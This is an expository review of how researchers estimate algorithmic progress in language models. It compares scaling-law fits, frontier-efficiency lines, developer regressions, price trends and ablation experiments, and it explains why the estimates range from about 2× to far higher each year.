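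The 60–95% and the "slightly under two-thirds" come from the same fitted trend, but the first splits up a fall in perplexity, while the second splits up orders of magnitude of effective compute, which count the same whether they come from software or chips. In the fitted formula, ten times as many parameters cuts the model-size term by 14%, while ten times as much effective data cuts the data term by only 9%. Nearly all of the fitted software progress is in data efficiency, so it accounts for less of the fall in perplexity per order of magnitude than growth in model size does. This part of the explanation depends on the fit's division between data and parameter efficiency, which is shaky.

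The result also depends on which models are compared. Software had only about a year to improve between the 2018 transformer and GPT-2, while the model and its dataset grew enormously. Between the 2012 RNN and the 2016 LSTM, software had four years to improve and scaling was modest. The two-thirds figure averages out these differences because it uses steady trends for the whole period.

### Lines through the cheapest models

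A simpler method, which needs no scaling law, is to pick a capability level, find the first model to reach it, and then find later models that each reached it with less compute than any before them. A line through these models shows how fast the required compute is falling. In a 2026 essay published by Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls this the "lines on a graph" approach, as opposed to "fancy statistics".

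The result depends heavily on the performance level chosen. Ho and colleagues found in an appendix that the compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, compared with 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. Erdil and Besiroglu found a much larger spread in image classification, with a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and about three weeks for 88%, because early methods might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach the harder target. The fitted formula avoids this problem by using every model at once, but its estimate is wrong if the assumed relationship between compute, time and performance is wrong.

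### Estimates from a combined capability score

Perplexity on Wikipedia is a poor guide to what chatbots can do, and most benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models reach the top of the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) avoided these problems by combining 38 benchmarks into the capability score behind the ECI. The best models gained 0.55 units a year on the paper's own scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

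The main estimate assumes that capability C rises linearly with the log of training compute F, so that C = k log F + b. The slope k measures the gain in capability from extra compute, and b represents software quality. To estimate k, the researchers used three of Meta's model families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, whose members share a training recipe but differ in compute. The average slope was 0.168. With that slope, b rose by 0.297 units a year among the leading models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×, a year.

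This implies that better software would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year with no growth in compute, a little over half of the actual rise. The range is very wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or from under a fifth of the rise to about nine-tenths. Expressed as equivalent growth in compute, it runs from 1× to 50× a year. Most of that uncertainty comes from the slope, k. The Llama 2 family gives a slope of 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×. If compute raises capability less, software must have contributed more to the observed rise. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no good reason to exclude it.

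Other choices gave other answers from much the same data:

- A regression on compute and release date together gave 20× a year (7–40×).
- Estimating k from all models, without restricting it to families, gave 2.7× (1.1–6.5×). This favors compute, as the fit in the study of office tasks did.
- Tracking the models with the best software at each date, which need not be the most capable ones, gave 9× (3–40×).
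- Drawing lines through the cheapest models gave a median of 10×, but individual capability bands ranged from 2× to 400×.

The paper presents the last method as a rough check. Its weakness is clearest with GPT-5, which appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and reached a similar capability with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that implies an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, per year.

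### Catch-up progress since 2023

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, relies entirely on lines drawn on a graph. Scher included distilled models because the aim was to estimate how quickly followers could match a capability that some model already had. The capability scores came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and most of the compute estimates came from Epoch AI. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to reach the median capability level fell 16× a year. An average across levels, weighted by Scher's own judgment of how much to trust each one, gave 57×.

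One level strongly influences the higher figure. Among models scoring at least 45, the fitted line drops about 300-fold in less than seven months, which becomes 30,000× when extended to a year. Without that level, the weighted average would be about 25×. The line starts with Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less. Scher agreed that nobody had made tenfold software progress in a week.

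A reader of the post argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model drove the results, since their developers had probably used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44× for the weighted average and still 16× for the median. The reader accepted that this objection was wrong but still thought the method overstated progress. Developers train later models harder for popular benchmarks, and the training data for some may have included the test questions. Many later models are also reasoning models, which replace some training compute with a larger amount of inference compute.

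Scher's comparison of two Alibaba models illustrates the last point. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model cost more to run on the benchmarks because it generated many more tokens before answering. Scher considers the higher running cost acceptable when the question is whether a dangerous capability is affordable at all, since a single task costs little. That cost is harder to accept when measuring how much compute better software saves.

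Scher's overall estimate was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Scher expected the least compute needed for a score of 65 to fall about 20-fold in the year to late September 2026, and the reader expected it to fall about 13-fold. These predictions were similar, and the two mainly disagreed about how much of such a fall should count as progress in training methods.

### A best guess of 10× a year

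In the 2026 essay, Anson Ho reviewed all of these estimates and guessed that software progress was about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Unlike the 2024 figure, this includes post-training and is meant to count all training compute. Ho considers the number very provisional and gives more weight to the general finding that compute requirements fall several-fold each year. A comparison of two OpenAI models, which does not depend on a fitted formula, suggests 2–5× a year. The newer model, gpt-oss-20b, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

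The essay also corrects the 2024 paper. Parker Whitfill, an economist who works on these estimates, found a bug in the paper's code. Fixing the bug changed the numbers little, but with updated data the 95% interval widened to 1.5–64× a year. The original interval makes the estimate look much more precise than its lead author now considers it.

| Estimate | Method | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
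| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Fitted formula, images | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho and colleagues | Fitted formula, pretraining | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3×, later 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Slopes within Llama families | 6× | 1–50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Lines through cheapest models | 10× | 2–400× |
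| Scher, MIRI | Lines, catch-up progress | 16× or 57× | 2–30,000× |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI | Judgment | 10× | 2–50× |

The ranges differ in kind. In the two rows of lines, they run from the slowest to the fastest capability level. Anson Ho's is an 80% interval, and the rest are 95% intervals or combinations of several 95% intervals. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's separate estimate is 3× a year.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives the older, lower figure of 2–6× a year, citing the 2024 study. The 3–60× range that Barnett cites mixes different quantities, since the low end is progress in pretraining and the high end is the speed of catching up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools the language and vision rates with a 3.2× yearly fall in the hardware-adjusted price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on GPQA. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic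 progress (v2)*, Byrnes also noticed that some of these figures agree closely, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months from Epoch AI, Amodei and a study of prices. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the first figure describes errors in predicting Wikipedia text, the second is an executive's guess about total savings, and the third concerns the cost of using models.

### Why the intervals are so wide

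Companies rarely disclose the training compute of their best models, so analysts have to leave those models out or guess. Leaving them out can change the answer. For example, OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier with less compute, which would make the fall in compute from Grok 3 onward look much less steep. Guessing causes errors when a method looks for the model that used the least compute, because any model whose compute is badly underestimated will appear to set a record. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200× a year, which Scher traced to a couple of wrong entries in the database.

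Better data on compute would not solve the next problem, which is that compute and time rise together. In the ECI work, the best models gain 0.55 units a year while their training compute grows about 5× a year. If each 2.7× increase in compute (one unit of natural logarithm) adds 0.20 units, compute growth explains 0.32 of the yearly gain, and software needs to improve only 3× a year to explain the rest. If it adds only 0.12 units, compute growth explains 0.19, and software needs to improve 20× a year. Both combinations fit the frontier trend equally well. Choosing between them requires models that differ in compute but not in date or method, and the main ECI estimate had only 12 of those.

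Post-training biases the estimates in different directions in different studies. Ho and colleagues left it out, so their rate omits any gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Scher's estimates include those gains, but the compute figures mostly cover pretraining. Scher assumed that post-training added less than 10% to compute for the vast majority of the models, but acknowledged that it added much more for Grok 4. This assumption becomes less reliable as companies spend more on reinforcement learning, and where it is wrong, the estimated saving is too large.

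## Comparisons between developers: compute or proprietary methods

Ho and colleagues assumed that software quality depends only on the date when they fitted their formula to past language models. Whitfill points out that, taken literally, this gives Anthropic, xAI and academic groups equally good algorithms in 2025. Their algorithms actually differed in quality, which matters because developers choose how much compute to use partly based on how well their methods work in small experiments. Compute and software quality are therefore correlated, so an analyst who can see only the compute will misjudge how much each contributed.

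### An example with two laboratories

Suppose that ten times as much training compute always adds 10 points to a model's score, and that better software adds 5 points a year, about as much as tripling compute. Laboratory A's methods are always worth 5 points more than laboratory B's, and A also uses ten times as much compute.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 10^25 FLOP, score 65 | 10^26 FLOP, score 80 |
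| Laboratory B | 10^24 FLOP, score 50 | 10^25 FLOP, score 65 |

An analyst who doesn't know about A's better methods would notice that two models, one from each year, both used 10^25 FLOP and scored 65, so software would appear not to have improved. Within each year, models with ten times the compute scored 15 points higher, so compute would seem to explain each laboratory's whole gain.

Now suppose instead that B has ten times A's compute. In year 1 A scores 55 with 10^24 FLOP and B scores 60 with 10^25. In year 2 A scores 70 with 10^25 FLOP and B scores 75 with 10^26. Ten times the compute now seems to add only 5 points, while the score at 10^25 FLOP rises by 10 in a year. The analyst would conclude that a year of software progress is equivalent to 100× more compute, when the true rate is still about 3×.

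Whitfill proves the same result for the data term in the Ho formula. Estimates of software progress are too low if developers with better methods use more data, and too high if they use less. Either is plausible. Companies with the largest datasets probably also have the best data engineers, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that spending on compute produces better algorithms. But a company with better algorithms can release the leading model without an enormous dataset, so it has less reason to build one. In simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates from the Ho study, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and data was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much Whitfill assumed developers differ.

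The suggestion that software progress might be nine times slower than the Ho estimate comes from comparing two estimates of the exponent on data. Controlled experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give an exponent of about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the Ho fit. The rate of progress is the yearly effect divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times larger makes the rate nine times lower. That would cut the growth in data efficiency from about 2.5× a year to about 1.1×. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

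Selection bias probably can't explain the whole gap between the exponents, though. In Whitfill's simplified model, if data had as large an effect as the experiments suggest, any growth in training sets above about 12% a year would account for more than the entire measured fall in loss, and software would have had to get worse. Training sets grew much faster than that. Whitfill calls the figure a first pass and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The direction of the error is still unknown.

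### A regression on 809 models

Analysts can remove part of the problem by estimating a separate level of quality for each developer. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and fitted this formula:

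ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + residual

In this equation, y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which the researchers used because scores flatten out near 0% and 100%. "Period" is a constant for each of three release periods and captures progress that all developers share. "Developer" is a constant for each of ten major companies and each of three groups of smaller ones, and represents proprietary methods. The residual is the part of the individual model's log-odds that the other terms don't explain.

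Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. At the same compute, models from the last period had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first, a gain equivalent to using 7.5 times the compute (0.88 orders of magnitude). The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3.5 each year. But the whole gain came between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third. Among the 122 models from major developers, the gain was only about 2.2× and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

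Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among the major developers. Developer effects explained 14–18%, and the release period only a few percent. These are shares of the differences between models, which can differ greatly from shares of progress. If every developer adopted the same tenfold improvement in the same month, it would explain none of the differences between models released afterward, even though it raised all their scores.

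The residuals account for 47% of the variation. Part of that share is an artifact of the sample, which comes mostly from a Hugging Face leaderboard for open-weight models. Mertens and colleagues traced 770 of the leaderboard's models to 211 base models and recorded each fine-tuned version as having the same training text as its base. Versions of the same base therefore have almost the same recorded compute but different scores.

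Developer effects capture only advantages that last for the whole period. If a company scales up just as its methods improve, the gains from better methods are counted as gains from compute. The estimates are also weakest for the companies of most interest. The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are each equivalent to about ten times the compute of a small developer, but none is statistically distinguishable from zero.

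### The 80–90% figure

Mertens and colleagues' best-known result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They divided the scores of the top models from the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, among the terms of the formula. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on the starting point chosen for the calculation. The published coefficients reproduce both shares if the starting point is a model trained with about 10^18 FLOP, nearly a million times less compute than Llama 2 70B. A higher starting point would lower both shares.

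The paper separately breaks down the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the change of developer +0.3 and the residual −1.3. Compute alone therefore more than accounts for the improvement. The negative residual means that, relative to Llama 2, GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than the formula predicts, possibly because the compute figure is too high.

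OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of 4 × 10^27 FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.ai. In its analysis of OpenAI's compute spending, Epoch AI estimates that the company trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision. Even the largest of these clusters, running at full speed for the longest time, would reach only 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. At 40% utilization, the range is about 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26. Epoch AI's list of the largest training runs gives a lower figure, 6.4 × 10^25, but it is inferred from benchmark scores. That method is off by an average factor of 2.2 on models with known compute, and using it here would be circular.

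Compute's share of the growth changes a lot with these figures, even if the fitted value of β stays the same:

| Source of GPT-4.5's compute | FLOP | Compute's contribution (log-odds) | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 4 × 10^27 | 2.9 | 115% |
| Epoch AI, largest cluster | 5.7 × 10^26 | 2.3 | 89% |
| Epoch AI, smallest cluster | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.7 | 68% |
| Epoch AI, from benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10^25 | 1.5 | 59% |

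Mertens and colleagues anticipated the objection and repeated the analysis without any LifeArchitect figures. Compute still came out as the main cause, but the repeat analysis overcounts the compute of its new top model, DeepSeek-V3. It lists the model at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the 6ND rule gives for all 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Epoch AI puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 16 times less. With that figure, compute's contribution falls from 1.5 to about 0.55, out of a rise of 1.8. The overcount would also make DeepSeek look inefficient, and Mertens and colleagues estimate that it has only 2.3 times the efficiency of a small developer, compared with 60 times for Microsoft.

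The effect of compute may also be weaker at the frontier than in the sample as a whole. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47, and shared progress was equivalent to about 50× more compute, compared with 7.5× in the full sample. Errors in the compute figures would lower the estimated effect of compute, so 50× is probably too high. Still, the choice of sample alone changes the estimate of software progress nearly sevenfold.

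Finally, the main analysis leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the compute they use while answering is unknown. Including them lowers the estimated contribution of training compute to frontier progress, though compute remains the largest factor. The sample also ends before GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

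### Below the frontier

Proprietary and shared methods matter much more for small models. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15%. Google's Flan-UL2 reached 16.6% with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached 18.0% with 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction in compute. Shared progress added 0.7 to the log-odds and the difference between developers added 0.8, together slightly more than the 1.4 lost to the smaller training run. With small developers included, the reduction was 8,000-fold.

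Some of the differences attributed to developers' "secret sauce" have other explanations. Nvidia made Minitron by pruning a larger model and distilling it, so the recorded compute leaves out most of the compute behind the result. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues suggest experimentation, specialization and fine-tuning as possible reasons, but errors in the recorded compute would also widen the gap.

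### Why prices measure something else

Prices might be another measure of software progress, since cheaper small models lower the price of using AI. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running three benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025 by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. They measured how fast the price of reaching a given score fell among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. It fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, and 11.7 a year on AIME, a mathematics competition. The estimate for software engineering was 4.7, but with only 13 data points the interval ran from 0.7 to 32.

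To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any provider can host, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Among the best-value models, the price of a given score fell about 4.6× a year on both GPQA-Diamond and AIME. Adjusting for a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs leaves about 3×, which they attribute to algorithms, defined to include better data and distillation. The result depends on considering only the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell just 1.2× a year, less than would be expected from cheaper hardware alone.

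An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell far faster, by 9× to 900× a year depending on the benchmark and the score. It used the price per token, but reasoning models can be cheap per token and expensive per answer because they write so many tokens. *The Price of Progress* also covers a later period and many more models. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose 3× to 18× a year, and about half of the progress on GPQA-Diamond disappears when the cost of running the test is held constant.

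A 3× yearly fall in price does not mean that training became 3× more efficient, because developers can train a small model well past the Chinchilla ratio to make it cheap to run. By the Hoffmann formula, a model with an eighth of Chinchilla's parameters could reach the same loss if it trained on about 14 times as much text. Training would take 1.8 times as much compute, but each token would cost roughly an eighth as much to generate, so the price could fall about eightfold even though training became less efficient. Reasoning models can save training compute but cost more to run. Prices also fall when providers accept lower profits or fit more users' requests onto each chip, neither of which changes the training run.

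The better measure depends on the purpose. A regulator with a training-compute threshold needs to know how fast the compute needed to train a model of a given capability is falling. Someone asking whether AI systems could speed up AI research needs to know how much compute a model takes to run, since that determines how many automated researchers a given number of chips can support. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the second question and attributes 45% of the uncertainty in its answer to the rate of efficiency progress, more than to all its other inputs combined.

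## Experiments that remove one improvement at a time

Researchers who fit formulas to published models are limited to what developers chose to train, but experimenters can train the missing models themselves. One way to do this is an ablation, in which they swap one component of a modern model for its older equivalent and train it again. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the main changes to language models between 2012 and 2023. They also trained old and new architectures at several sizes to see whether the gains changed with scale. The first version of their paper, from November 2025, extrapolated to more compute and gave larger totals than the November 2026 revision. Unlabeled numbers below are from the revision.

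### Small gains from single changes

The baseline was a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. Each variant trained on 20 tokens per parameter from C4, a public collection of web text. By the 6ND rule, that took about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP. The team tried several learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters) for every variant. They compared how much compute the variants needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved. These were very weak models, since a loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of about 200, while Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 is a perplexity of about 7.

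| Modern component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding, which tells the model how far apart tokens are | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler rescaling method | Layer normalization | 1.09× |
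| Newer learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

Each of these gains is below 2×, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to build a "Retro" Transformer close to the 2017 original. The four separate gains multiply to 3.55×, but the modern model's measured advantage over the Retro model was only 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so an observer would give the modern engine too much credit.

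The size of this overlap is uncertain. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted through models of several sizes, but comparing individual training runs gives 2.7×, much closer to 3.55×. The overlap is clearer in the comparison with the LSTM, the main architecture before the Transformer. The modern Transformer's total advantage over the LSTM is 7.9× by the fitted curves and 5.9× by individual runs, both well below the 21.7× from multiplying the separate gains.

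Some improvements are hard to test on tiny models, so the team used estimates from other research of about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9× gives 75.8×. That is probably too high because it assumes that the extra gains do not overlap, and the team found overlap between such gains in its own experiments. Even so, it is about 290 times smaller than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues extrapolated from published models.

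### An advantage that grows with compute

The team thinks the gap arose because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was small in small runs and grew with run size. To test this, they trained both architectures at a range of sizes, on 40 tokens per parameter. For both, loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of −0.093 for the modern Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore cut the Transformer's loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%.

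Because of that difference, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with C FLOP. Dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain, which grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4× for every tenfold increase in compute. In the first version of the paper, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16. The Retro Transformer's exponent was almost the same as the modern one's, so the tested changes to the Transformer since 2017 moved its curve to the left with little change in its slope.

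### Kaplan's allocation and Chinchilla's

The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most extra compute should go into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the developer should instead increase both by about the same factor, 3.2.

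The two rules give similar allocations for small runs but diverge as compute grows. If both give 20 tokens per parameter at some scale, then after a thousandfold increase in compute Hoffmann's rule still gives about 20, while Kaplan's gives less than one. Developers did train models with few tokens per parameter, as Kaplan's rule recommends. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-3 used about 1.7 and Google's PaLM about 1.4.

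GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. By the Hoffmann formula, a model with 32 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens would have reached the same loss with about 40% of the compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that dividing compute better between parameters and tokens reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM. Gundlach and colleagues get a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, far below PaLM's compute. Both estimates show a saving, but they differ on how quickly it grows with scale.

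Correcting the allocation required no new architecture. The measured gain from this correction still rises as compute grows, because the baseline is an allocation that gets worse at larger scales and that no developer would now choose.

### Extrapolating to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as the compute budget for 2023. The total gain over the LSTM at that scale has three parts.

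| Change | Gain | Share of the orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's allocation | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All improvements with a constant gain | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the estimated progress on a logarithmic scale, which is very different from a steady flow of new ideas that each slightly reduce the compute needed for training. The Transformer dates from 2017 and the Chinchilla correction from 2022, and much of the later gain attributed to them came from larger training runs. As in the earlier example with two inputs, most of the 352× is an interaction between the algorithm and compute.

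The 3,360× is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× from the statistical fit. The team suggests that data selection, tokenizers, many small untested improvements or errors in the exponents could explain the difference. The totals also cover different periods, since Ho and colleagues' starts in 2014 and Gundlach and colleagues' in 2012. The yearly rates are easier to compare, at 2.1× for the experiments and 2.83× for the fit.

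The first version of the paper estimated 725× for the switch to the Transformer and 6,930× in total at the same compute. It also extended the curves to about 10^23 FLOP, where the total passed 20,000×. This larger total looks close to Ho and colleagues' estimate, but it depends on the older exponents and on a compute scale ten times higher.

The paper's 2023 compute figure of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is also low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the figure follows the trend for all notable models, not just the largest, and GPT-3 had already used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. On the same curves, the gain for the largest models would be greater than 3,360×.

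For a developer whose compute stays fixed, the gain would be much smaller. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms improved efficiency only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would give in ten years. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organization Forethought, makes a similar calculation with numbers from the first version of their paper. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400× when compute followed its historical path, but 155× when compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 in the second, where almost all of the gain came from the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer.

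This affects proposals to limit training compute. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, because the compute needed for a given capability is expected to fall 3× a year. Forethought argues that the restrictions on research would be less necessary if most gains need larger runs. Slowing algorithmic research while letting compute grow would work less well. With enough compute, even a badly built Transformer beats an LSTM by perhaps 100×, so researchers would almost certainly notice the advantage.

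### Progress relative to what

When gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of progress depends on the algorithm used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts, for each token. The models share one design and differ only in compute, which grows exponentially. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises 63% a year. But they are always about 2× more efficient than dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for each token, so the rate by that comparison is 0%.

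Even though no one has invented anything during the series, compute growth of 3.5× a year is enough to produce the 63% by the C^0.39 formula. The figure correctly describes how quickly LSTMs fall behind, and it is the right one for estimating how much compute the methods of 2012 would need today. But it doesn't show whether next year's models will use compute better than this year's, and a researcher could keep measuring rapid progress against the LSTM long after useful improvements had stopped.

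The 0% depends on the mixture-of-experts gain being constant, which looks wrong. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) that the efficiency gap between mixture-of-experts and dense models widens as the model and the training budget grow. Forethought reads their results as a gain of 20× at 10^20 FLOP, and cites another study that gives 7× at 10^22. These figures are hard to reconcile with a widening gap, because the larger gain comes at a hundredth of the compute. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives an example of a 40% saving at 10^20 FLOP, a gain of only 1.7×.

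A commenter on *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum post about the paper, explained how researchers could underestimate the gain from mixture-of-experts models. Using one in eight experts for each token saves about 3× in compute, and using one in 32 saves about 6×. Getting the full saving requires training on three or six times as many tokens per active parameter, respectively. A study that uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters for dense and mixture-of-experts models will understate the difference.

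The revised paper keeps 2× as a conservative figure and acknowledges that newer ways of scaling the number of experts may depend on compute. If they do, the rate measured against dense Transformers is above zero and the example needs different numbers, but the choice of reference still changes the rate.

### An earlier survey of compute-dependent advances

In May 2025, Epoch AI published a guest post on the same question, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), which summarized research by a group at the University of Chicago. In the post, an advance is compute-independent if its benefits appear in small runs and continue in large ones, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or even does harm, until runs are large.

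*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimated the Transformer's gain in compute efficiency from the 2017 study that introduced it. On one of that study's translation tests, the best older model took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and the basic Transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10^18, about 23 times less. A larger Transformer matched a group of older models with about 52 times less. The paper put the gain at 20–50× and classed the Transformer as compute-dependent, because other researchers had found LSTMs more efficient at small scales. It also classed mixture-of-experts designs (about 7×) and sparse attention (4.8–7×), in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones, as compute-dependent.

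The group tested some of the techniques on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing how tokens affect one another, together gave a 3.5× gain. FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations, so this figure is not directly comparable with Gundlach and colleagues' FLOP-based gains. The techniques classed as compute-dependent made the smaller models worse and only matched the baseline in larger ones. This fits the theory, but the experiments did not reach a scale where those techniques helped, and the 10–50× gains come entirely from the literature.

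Josephson estimated that compute-dependent advances made up perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. On a logarithmic scale, their share is about 86%, based on the survey's top estimates for the Transformer, sparse attention and mixture of experts, which multiply to 2,450×, and a gain of 3.5× from compute-independent advances. Some of the classifications are also weak, because the group treated a technique's absence from small models as evidence that it needs scale. Multi-query attention, for example, became common in large models because it saves memory, which was scarce there, and the survey lists no gain in training compute for it.

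### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The experiments in the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper used 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, with the LSTM runs all below 10^17. Extending the LSTM curve to 2023 compute therefore means extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Epoch AI points out that scale-dependence could change with scale, so the gap between the curves might stop widening. After talking to Gundlach, Anson Ho had the impression that the project simply had little compute.

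Small errors in the exponents also change the extrapolated gain a lot. Under the power-law formula, if a more accurate LSTM exponent shrank the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, the gain extrapolated over seven orders of magnitude would fall about sevenfold. If it widened the gap by a quarter, the gain would rise about elevenfold. Gundlach and colleagues tried changes of 25% in both directions and found that the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction still explained most of the progress, so the ranking is much more reliable than the 352× estimate.

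Tuning probably favored the Transformer, even though the team spent the same effort on each architecture. They tuned the learning rate at four or more sizes and extrapolated it to the others. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have done very little work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for large LSTMs would narrow the gap between the slopes and reduce the 352× figure. In a similar case, researchers long believed that plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a later study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

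The Transformer's exponent has better support. Another research group, using the same tokenizer and slightly different data, found values from 0.092 to 0.106, a range that includes the team's 0.093. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different text, so the exponent depends on more than the architecture.

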